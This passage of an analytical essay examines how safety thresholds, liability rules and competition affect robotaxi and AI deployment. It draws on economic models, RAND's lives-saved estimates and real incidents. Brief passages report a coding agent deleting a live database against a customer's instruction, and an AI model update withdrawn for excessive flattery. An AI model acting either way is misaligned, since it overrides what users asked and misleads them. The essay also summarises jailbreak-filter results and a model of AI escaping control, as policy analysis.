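A very low standard has no effect, because the company would exceed it anyway. If the standard is between S = 0.95 and S = 1.73, the company waits to launch until its cars comply. If the standard is higher, the company launches early and accepts full liability until its cars comply. A minimum safety rule has similar effects, but it rules out an early launch because the company can't sell any cars until they comply.

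Neither rule affects long-run safety unless the standard is above the level the company would have reached anyway. The company keeps investing after it has met the standard because buyers still bear part of the cost of accidents and will pay more for a safer car.

| Level of safety | S | Accidents per 100 cars a year | Safety multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company launches without liability | 0.95 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
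| Selling the cars starts to do more good than harm | 1.19 | 9.7 | 0.8 |
| Best negligence standard | 1.356 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Same as ordinary cars | 1.57 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Long run without liability | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The best negligence standard would allow self-driving cars to have 15% more accidents than ordinary cars. Both this standard and the best minimum safety rule are stricter than the level at which selling self-driving cars starts to do more good than harm, though Dawid and Muehlheusser don't give a figure for the minimum safety rule.

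### Why the best standard is below human safety

At S = 1.356, the extra accidents cause about $445 of damage a year per self-driving car. The company has no competitors, so it charges a high price, and only about 6% of buyers choose its car. Those buyers each value it at $625 to $1,000 a year more than an ordinary car, so every sale creates more benefit than harm despite the extra accidents.

On that reasoning alone, the cars could go on sale at S = 1.19. The best standard is higher because a monopolist would otherwise invest too slowly, and a higher standard pushes it to invest faster. Raising the standard to human parity would speed up investment further, but buyers would have to wait longer for a product they want.

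This result depends on adding the buyers' gains to everyone's losses. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car gets no benefit from its owner's free time. If society counted the extra damage double, the damage would come to about $890 per car, more than the average buyer's gain of about $810. People who object more strongly to risks they haven't chosen would therefore want a higher standard, even if they accepted the rest of the model.

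The model also leaves out the public backlash that could follow an early crash, even though the cars would launch among people who say they want machines several times safer than human drivers. It makes another generous assumption, that buyers know how safe the cars are. Most robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates, and a company gains little from safety that customers can't see.

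In the model, safety comes only from spending, but real companies also learn from driving. If a company's cars improved faster once they were carrying passengers, an early launch would be more valuable than it is in the model.

### A fivefold threshold in the same model

Dawid and Muehlheusser's equations can be used to test a demand for cars several times safer than human drivers, although they did not test one themselves. Suppose a regulator bans the sale of cars below a given multiple of human drivers' safety, and the company bears no liability. A threshold of up to 2.1 affects when the company invests and launches, but not how safe its cars eventually become. A threshold between about 2.1 and 2.8 makes them safer in the long run. Above about 2.8, including at a fivefold threshold, the company never starts, because reaching and maintaining the required safety costs more than it can ever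 earn back.

The exact cut-offs deserve little weight. Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what safety investment costs, so they chose values that gave plausible launch dates and ensured that liability could eventually end development. The 29% limit also depends on those values. Waymo's cars already have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so the model underestimates how safe a robotaxi can profitably be. The general pattern is more credible. A threshold can be too low to matter or too high to reach, and the range in which it makes the final product safer may be narrow.

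### When safety is cheap and when it is costly

*Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) added the interaction between self-driving and human-driven cars. In its model, a government sets the carmaker's share of liability and pays for roadside equipment that helps self-driving cars communicate. The carmaker then chooses its price and level of safety, and consumers choose which kind of car to buy.

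A safer self-driving car also avoids some crashes that human drivers would have caused. This makes human-driven cars cheaper to own, so the company's investment in safety benefits its rivals. In the main numerical example, raising the safety level from 1 to 2 cuts the chance that a self-driving car causes a crash when it meets a human-driven one from 7.1% to 3.3%. Going from 2 to 3 cuts that chance by only 0.3 percentage points, but cuts the chance that the human driver causes a crash by 0.6 points. Past a certain level, more safety reduces demand for self-driving cars. The company may still invest beyond that level because doing so reduces its liability costs.

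In this model, the best liability rule depends on the cost of safety. If safety is cheap, the carmaker will make very safe cars anyway, and liability mainly raises their price and keeps people in more dangerous human-driven ones. The carmaker should pay for none of the damage in that case. If safety is expensive, the carmaker would do too little without liability, so it should pay for all the damage. Dawid and colleagues judge these policies by the costs of accidents and roadside equipment. Unlike the earlier model, their model leaves out the pleasure or convenience of a self-driving car.

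Human drivers may also respond to safer cars by taking less care. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) found this effect in simulations where drivers saw that the roads had become safer. If so, a developer's spending on safety would prevent fewer crashes than expected.

### The case for strict liability

De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Dawid and Muehlheusser. They also studied a single maker of self-driving cars, which can pay a fixed cost for technology that makes precautions cheaper. In their model, a negligence standard always leads the carmaker to invest too little. Strict liability on both drivers and the carmaker leads it to invest the right amount, except when the technology would attract a new group of customers.

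Suppose new technology would save a carmaker $100 per car in precautions and prevent $300 of harm to other people, at a cost of $250 per car. Under strict liability, the company would save $400 per car, so it invests. Under negligence, it already avoids paying for accidents by meeting the standard, so it would save only $100 and doesn't invest. It may save even less, because courts would expect more care from a company with better technology.

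The two models reach different conclusions largely because they differ on who pays for a crash when the carmaker has met the standard. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, the car's owner remains liable and is therefore willing to pay more for a safer car. De Chiara and colleagues assume that the loss falls on the victim, who isn't the carmaker's customer. A negligence standard is therefore much more attractive in a country that makes owners or their insurers pay for every crash.

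De Chiara and colleagues also considered different liability rules for people and machines. If human drivers pay for accidents only when they are careless but carmakers always pay, fewer people buy self-driving cars, because careful drivers have no liability to avoid by switching. The reverse arrangement can lead too many people to buy them. They suggest strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it is mature, especially if pedestrians and other potential victims can also help prevent accidents.

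In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) modeled robots that can work alone in some conditions and need a human operator in others. They found that no combination of strict liability and negligence consistently led to more output, more research and greater overall benefit than the rest. In their model, a monopolist could also spend too much on research, a result one would not expect from either of the other models.

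### What companies have done when liability rose

The evidence on liability and innovation is just as mixed. In a 1988 survey by McGuire that Dawid and Muehlheusser cite, about a third of companies said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and the same share said it had kept them from introducing new products.

In a 1993 study of large US manufacturers in the 1980s, Viscusi and Moore found that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. This suggests that liability encourages innovation on average, but the correlation could also arise because companies developing unfamiliar products have both larger research budgets and higher premiums.

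*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It examines the lawsuits over jaw and breast implants that led DuPont and other suppliers to stop selling materials to implant makers. Patenting of other implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could still buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants can't explain the whole decline. The suppliers' own patenting didn't fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

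In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from most of this liability, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. It didn't rise above its usual level to make up the shortfall, so some inventions were probably lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any harm those devices might have done.

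Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves have had a more limited effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. Its other products were unaffected, its patenting did not slow, and new applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

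These results fit parts of each model. Liability seems to make products safer when the liable company can fix the problem and earns enough to make fixing it worthwhile. It does the most damage when it falls on a supplier that can leave the market. A robotaxi company resembles the first case, and a maker of general-purpose chips resembles the second.

Safety regulation can also replace some liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that medical devices approved through the FDA's strictest process were largely protected from lawsuits under state law, and lawsuits over those devices fell. A company may accept a demanding threshold more readily if meeting it brings similar protection, but people injured by an approved product may then find it harder to get compensation.

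### Rivals in a race

A monopolist can wait until its product is safe enough without losing the market, but a company with rivals has to weigh each month of extra testing against the chance that one of them launches first.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled an extreme version in *Racing to the precipice*. Teams compete to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down by the same amount. When all the teams know one another's abilities, the leader chooses

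s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is its lead over the second team, and e measures how much it matters to each team that it wins and not a rival. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 if e is 0.25, but only 0.2 if e is 1. Any higher, and the second team could gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

A safety threshold that binds every team can lead the front-runner to exceed it. If no team's safety may fall below 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose perfect safety and still win, because the second team can't reduce its safety any further. If the threshold binds only the leader, a less careful team may take the lead.

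In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would handle dangerous capabilities. The revision reserved OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit the damage, but one company's carelessness could still lead another to spend less on safety.

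Competition can also reward safety. In the simulation of competing carmakers described earlier, companies that committed to a minimum quality did better than those that committed to a launch date. Customers have to be able to check such a promise, and a car's crash record is easier to check than a new AI system's chance of causing a disaster.

### When one company's accident hurts the others

Suppose a serious crash would cost the robotaxi industry $10 billion in lost business, spread evenly by market share. A company with 10% of the market would lose $1 billion, and its rivals would lose $9 billion. The company would therefore spend too little on preventing the crash, even if it cared only about profit and knew the risk exactly. A company with 80% of the market would lose $8 billion, so it would have a much stronger reason to prevent one.

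Accidents involving one company's medical products can either reduce or increase innovation by its rivals. In the lawsuit study, companies that weren't defendants also introduced fewer new devices of the type in dispute, though their decline was smaller. Lost reputation is one possible cause, but they may also have feared lawsuits of their own or stricter rules. Galasso and Luo also cite research in which drug withdrawals reduced rivals' projects, and other research linking product recalls to more innovation by rivals, who may have seen a chance to win customers.

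Waymo's robotaxi ridership grew in the months after Cruise's suspension, so customers apparently distinguished between the two companies. But a legislature that responded to one company's crash by banning driverless cars would punish every company. A common safety threshold protects careful companies from this risk, so they have a reason to support one.

### Reasons to hide an accident

A company that reports an accident may face lawsuits, a suspension or a failed safety test. Purely on financial grounds, it will report only if

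cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

If reporting crashes would cost a company $50 million and it has a 20% chance of being caught hiding them, the penalty must be more than $250 million to make hiding them a losing bet. A strict threshold can sharply raise the cost of reporting for a company near the line. As calculated earlier, three more serious-injury crashes would have made Waymo's record fail a fivefold test. Nothing suggests that Waymo has hidden any, but a company in that position would gain a lot by leaving out a few.

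Medical devices provide unusually direct evidence that openness can be costly for manufacturers. The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, but from 1999 to 2019 it also ran a separate system, covering 100 types of device, whose reports it did not publish. Galasso and Luo found that making such reports public made lawsuits substantially more likely. Publication helps patients and doctors avoid dangerous devices, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to report as little as they can.

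Lawsuits can even discourage manufacturers from fixing their products. If a manufacturer redesigns a product during a lawsuit, the plaintiffs may use the change as evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before making changes. This may be one reason that companies introduce fewer new products during litigation.

Cruise was suspended partly because of what it had told regulators about a crash, which shows that hiding information can hurt a company far more than the accident itself. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser recommend detailed event recorders and decision logs that let investigators reconstruct a crash. Such records make concealed faults more likely to be discovered, which deters concealment even when a company is too small to pay a large penalty. A regulator can also encourage reporting by treating a company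 that promptly reports and repairs a fault more leniently than one whose fault someone else discovers.

### Spending on what the test measures

A company that has to meet a threshold will put its money into whatever the threshold counts. Suppose $10 million would prevent either 20 minor injuries or one blocked fire engine a week. If the regulator counts only injuries, the company will spend the money on preventing injuries, even if the blocked fire engines do more harm.

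Waymo has had trouble on California's freeways, which its published safety comparison excludes. That trouble fits this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the company neglected anything. Companies also have good reasons to work on the most common crashes first.

Di and colleagues distinguish rules about a machine's behavior from rules about its results. Rules about behavior, such as stopping at a red light, are easy to state but may fail in unfamiliar situations. Rules about results let engineers find the best method, but they also give companies a reason to improve only the recorded results. A regulator could combine a crash threshold with separate tests of rare hazards, and keep some test scenarios secret so that companies can't prepare only for the tests.

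AI developers face the same temptation with user ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company later said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

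### Fixed costs and the number of companies

Much of the cost of meeting a threshold is the same however many cars a company eventually runs. The company has to develop the software, drive the test miles and assemble the evidence before it earns much. If robotaxis could earn the industry $10 billion over their lifetime, and each company had to spend $2 billion to qualify, at most five companies could break even. If a stricter threshold raised the cost to $5 billion, only two could.

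When regulators require more evidence of safety, companies that already have it gain a larger advantage. This may help explain why only Waymo still holds a California permit for driverless deployment, although the software is expensive to develop under any rules, which may also be a reason.

Having few companies can help safety, because each has more to lose from an accident that damages the whole industry and less reason to fear that a rival will launch first. But they can also charge high prices, which keeps more people in human-driven cars. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, the monopolist sells too few cars and invests too little in safety even when it faces no liability.

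A start-up with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so a $500 million judgment deters it no more than a $20 million one. Galasso and Luo warn that large suppliers could refuse to deal with AI and robotics start-ups, as happened with implants, because injured people would sue the supplier instead. Compulsory insurance would reduce both risks by ensuring that someone can pay, but it would also make entering the market more expensive.

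### Does everyday reliability pay for protection against disasters?

Companies that sell AI agents have a strong commercial reason to reduce ordinary mistakes, because customers notice them. Suppose an agent fails at one task in 20, costing $5 each time, and causes a $10 million disaster in one task in 10 million. The ordinary failures cost an average of 25 cents per task, and the disasters cost an average of $1. But a customer who runs 1,000 tasks will see about 50 ordinary failures and has only a 0.01% chance of seeing a disaster. That customer will probably choose the agent that makes fewer ordinary mistakes, although the disasters do four times as much harm.

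The customer may not bear most of the harm either. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's formula, a car owner never takes into account more than $50,000 of an accident's cost. The owner considers 56% of the cost of an average accident, about 5% of a $1 million accident, and 0.005% of a $1 billion one. The same kind of limit applies to any customer who can go bankrupt. Demand from buyers therefore gives developers the least reason, relative to the harm, to prevent the largest disasters.

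Even the everyday part of this demand has produced uneven results. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability hardly improved on general tasks. Newer models did break fewer rules, which could also help prevent serious harm.

Some spending protects against both kinds of failure. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it not to change anything. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically. This separation protects against a rare and severe failure, and customers had good reason to want it because the data was theirs.

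Customers have less reason to pay for protection when the victims are strangers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested filters meant to stop people from using Anthropic's models to help make weapons, including biological weapons. The filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. For a customer who only wants help with a spreadsheet, the filters make the product slightly worse and more expensive to run.

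Anthropic nevertheless introduced stronger protections of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough for its own policy to require them. So developers sometimes pay for protections that most buyers haven't asked for. Their reasons may include their own commitments, fear of regulation or lawsuits, and concern about harm. A rival without those reasons could save the money and offer a cheaper product.

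A reliability threshold set by customers wouldn't stop that rival. By the rule of three, showing that an agent causes a disaster less than once in 10 million tasks would take about 30 million tasks without a disaster. A customer who tries both products on 1,000 tasks would almost certainly see no difference in how well they prevent disasters, and might well choose the one without the filters.

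## What waiting costs and what launching early costs

A threshold that pushes developers to invest in safety also keeps their machines out of use until the machines meet it. In the meantime people go on doing the work, such as driving, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how such a wait would affect road deaths. They compared a policy that lets consumers use self-driving cars once they cause 10% fewer deaths than the average driver with policies that wait for 75% or 90% fewer (about 1.1, 4 and 10 times as safe).

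*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves's guide to the model behind the estimates, lists the inputs the user sets. They include how fast total driving grows, how much safer human-driven cars become, when self-driving cars arrive, how widely they spread, and whether people travel more because of them. Others are how safe self-driving cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 scenarios, but it doesn't predict any of these inputs, so the share of scenarios in which a policy does better is not the probability that it will do better.

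Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the results. In the short term, launching at 10% saved more lives than either stricter policy in nearly all scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in every scenario, and over half a million more in many. The article also puts the possible savings at thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

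RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares an early launch with a late one. In the first case, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of US miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

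### Where the extra lives come from

Kalra and Groves found that waiting did about as well as launching early only when the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they considered implausible. They argued that self-driving software learns from miles on the road, and that test fleets with safety drivers drive too few miles. Their result also depends on people using the cars once the law allows it.

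A simplified version of the two cases can separate these assumptions:

lives saved in a year = deaths without self-driving cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in deaths per mile

| Input | Early launch | Strict launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 | RAND |
| Reduction in deaths per mile at launch | 10% | 90% | RAND |
| Year the reduction reaches 90% | 2035 | 2040 | RAND |
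| Years from launch to 80% of miles | 40 | 30 | RAND |
| Yearly deaths without self-driving cars | 53,000 | 53,000 | Chosen to match RAND's totals |
| Path between these points | Straight line | Straight line | Assumption |
| Highest share of miles | 80% | 80% | Assumption |

By this estimate, an early launch saves 1.11 million lives and a launch under a strict safety standard saves 570,000, close to RAND's figures. Only about 76,000 of the 1.11 million are saved before 2035. The early launch saves more lives mainly because the cars already drive 30% of miles by the time they become very safe.

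If the cars could become 90% safer by 2035 without any deployment, a strict regulator would allow them five years sooner, and they would save 760,000 lives. This would reduce the early launch's advantage by about a third, which is the share that comes from faster learning. The rest comes from earlier adoption.

Early adoption may be slower than RAND assumed, since only 11% of the Americans Shariff and colleagues surveyed said they would ride in a self-driving car 10% safer than the average driver. If the cars' share of miles stayed at 11% until 2035 and then grew as before, an early launch would still save about 810,000 lives.

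### How large a backlash would cancel the gain

An early accident could do more damage than slow adoption. Suppose such an accident takes every self-driving car off the road for B years, during which the technology doesn't improve, and adoption then resumes where it stopped. By 2070, the cars would be only 50 − B years along their original path. If B is about 14, launching early would save no more lives by then than launching under the strict standard. A backlash that permanently cut the cars' use by about half, without stopping it entirely, would have the same effect.

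Groves himself warned of a longer pause, saying that an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years", in a San Francisco Chronicle story reproduced in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. In the calculation, a pause that long cuts the lives saved by an early launch to about 400,000, which is 175,000 fewer than a strict launch would save. But if a strict launch carried no such risk, a 20-year backlash would have to be about 76% likely before an early launch would save fewer lives on average.

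These results depend heavily on how fast the cars improve during the wait. The last row of the next table uses the halving time from the earlier delay calculation, under which cars go from 10% safer to 90% safer in 6.3 years. It keeps RAND's assumption that people adopt very safe cars faster.

| Improvement before wide deployment | Lives saved, early launch | Lives saved, strict launch | Backlash that cancels the difference |
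|---|---|---|---|
| 90% safer by 2040 (RAND's case) | 1.11 million | 570,000 | 14 years |
| 90% safer by 2035 | 1.11 million | 760,000 | 9 years |
| Harm halves every 2 years from 2020 | 1.14 million | 1.09 million | 1.3 years |

If the cars improve quickly without customers, even a short loss of public trust can therefore outweigh the benefit of launching early.

Kalra accepted much of this objection. In RAND's account, she said that a major backlash could cause "the greatest loss of life over time" and that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. *The Enemy of Good* likewise concludes that a middle ground may save the most lives. When RAND published the report, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor Nuro had influenced the work.

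### Has one accident ever stopped a technology for decades?

Nuclear power is the most worrying precedent. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, mainly in democracies. Their preliminary estimate is that the resulting air pollution took 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn against taking that figure literally, and they couldn't estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented.

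Both fear and economic interests contributed to opposition to nuclear power after Chernobyl. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more to politicians after the accident, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against it. Robotaxis also have organized opponents whose livelihoods are at stake, so a crash could affect the law long after passengers stop worrying about it.

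Supporters of early deployment can point to the same history, because much of the harm came from how governments and the public responded. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its nuclear plants and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that people then used so much less energy that the additional deaths in very cold weather outnumbered deaths from the accident itself. A government that expects to overreact to a crash could plan a more limited response in advance, such as suspending only the faulty software, instead of keeping the cars off the road until a crash is very unlikely.

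Self-driving cars have not yet suffered a backlash on that scale. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public two years later. Waymo's ridership also grew after Cruise's suspension. Minor incidents can still cause political trouble. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that people called for tighter regulation after a Waymo killed a popular neighborhood cat. Waymo kept expanding after the fatal Dallas crash of August 2026, but another car had hit the victim first, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react to a death they blamed on the software.

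### Who bears the risk

RAND's totals count every death equally. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin that fewer deaths overall may still be unacceptable if one group becomes safer at another's expense. If human drivers in a city killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 cyclists and pedestrians a year, self-driving cars that killed 40 occupants and 30 cyclists and pedestrians would reduce total deaths by 30%. But they would also kill 50% more cyclists and pedestrians, who had never agreed to ride in one.

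A utilitarian could reply that refusing the cars would save 10 lives a year but lose 40. But the cars would expose the 10 additional victims to a new danger for the sake of others' safety, and many moral views treat that as worse than failing to prevent an existing danger. Someone who holds such a view might require the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers for each group.

It would be hard to prove from mileage alone that self-driving cars are no deadlier to cyclists than human drivers are. If cyclists accounted for 2% of road deaths, it would take about 14 billion miles of driving, 50 times the distance needed for road deaths in general. Regulators would have to rely on injury data instead.

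Waymo's published injury data show no sign of such a shift, because crashes that injure pedestrians are down by about as much as serious-injury crashes. Averages for all pedestrians could still hide a problem for children or wheelchair users. In January 2026, a Waymo with no one inside struck a 9-year-old crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

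An early launch also concentrates risk in the first cities to allow it, while other cities later receive cars improved by fixing the mistakes made there. If the cars are already safer than local drivers, the first cities gain too. If the cars are less safe than human drivers at launch, as the best standard in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model would allow, the first cities take on extra risk that helps make the cars safer for other cities.

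### Failures that an average hides

A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver on average and still fail in ways a person would not. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) makes this point about the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, when a human driver would probably have stopped. A few strange failures don't refute RAND's argument if the cars prevent many more ordinary crashes, and RAND's model already counts deaths from every cause. But in the model, safety only changes gradually.

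Because self-driving cars in a fleet share software, a faulty update can make them all much more dangerous overnight. Suppose an update made them ten times as deadly as human drivers for one day. If they drove 80% of US miles, about 700 people would die that day. At Waymo's average daily mileage in the first half of 2026, the expected number of deaths would be 0.06. This is a reason to release updates to a few cars at a time, and to expand the fleet gradually even when its average record is good.

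Strange failures seem to explain few of Waymo's serious crashes so far. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that the company reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a sign or a light. Waymos might still brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, and ruling that out would require knowing how often human-driven cars are hit from behind on the same streets.

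### When slow adoption is right

Waiting has another benefit that RAND's model leaves out: people may learn that a technology is dangerous before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might lead to a disaster. Some sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. While no disaster occurs, society becomes more confident that none is coming:

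rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ is how quickly a disaster would appear. In the example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8.4%.

A sector should adopt once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on μ, on the damage a disaster would do, and on the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. In the example, this chance is 50%, the damage is one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year while the new one grows by 2.6%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, and no sector should switch for the first 18, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old.

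If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for a better technology because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, slow adoption is right when a disaster would be very harmful and hard to reverse, and when society can learn about the risk just by waiting. They acknowledge that early use might instead help people discover problems.

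Gans (2024) models that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Suppose that using a technology for one period brings a benefit of 1 but has a 30% chance of also doing 4 units of harm, and only widespread use would reveal whether it is harmful. The first period then has an expected value of −0.2. If adoption is reversible, society can stop after discovering harm, and there is a 70% chance of a second period worth 1. Counting that period at 90% of its value adds 0.63, so full adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss at the start. If adoption is irreversible, society should not adopt the technology at all with the same numbers. If the risk is 27% instead, irreversible adoption should begin with a little under half of possible uses.

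Robotaxis are closer to Gans's reversible case. Crashes become apparent as the cars operate, and Waymo withdrew from freeways within days of discovering a fault. The argument for waiting is stronger for an AI system that many industries rely on and whose harms take years to appear.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They judge each policy by its worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately or how much it cares about harm to others. The best policy by this measure caps how far the technology can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A company with worrying private information can still expand more slowly than the cap allows. A safety threshold, by contrast, may allow no deployment until a company proves its technology is safe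 enough, and the EU's registration cap doesn't rise as robotaxis prove safer.

Waiting can also give developers time to make a technology safer, but only if their safety work succeeds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this to advanced AI that might escape human control. Its model limits monthly risk and also limits delay to 12 months, in case a rival catches up. In the main scenario, safety research would take about 17 months to reduce the risk enough, even with all of a lab's computing power. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits. The scenario relies on forecasters' judgments because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

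### The 2017 scenarios and what happened

Under the straight-line assumptions used above, self-driving cars in RAND's early-launch case would now drive 12% of US miles and cause 42% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. In reality, the leading fleet drives less than 0.01% of US miles but has 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The reduction was already about 80% after only 7.1 million driverless miles.

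One company, Waymo, has therefore improved its cars rapidly without deploying them widely, which RAND called implausible. This weakens the argument that the public must accept large numbers of barely safer cars so that the cars can improve. But Waymo relied on years of supervised testing and then on small driverless services, so its progress doesn't show that it could have managed without any deployment. Its record also doesn't yet prove how much its cars reduce deaths or how safe they are on freeways.

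Waiting may also have done harm, even though Waymo succeeded. Its cars had 544 fewer injury crashes by the end of 2025 than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and a larger fleet of equally safe cars would have prevented more. But nobody knows how many more cars Waymo would have put on the road under looser rules, since cost, demand and its own caution also limited its growth.

RAND's other argument, about the head start in adoption, now applies to cars that are much safer than human drivers. If self-driving cars reduce deaths by 80%, keeping a fleet of Waymo's present size off the road for a year would result in about two more deaths. Once the cars could handle 1% of US driving, the same delay would result in about 260 more deaths.
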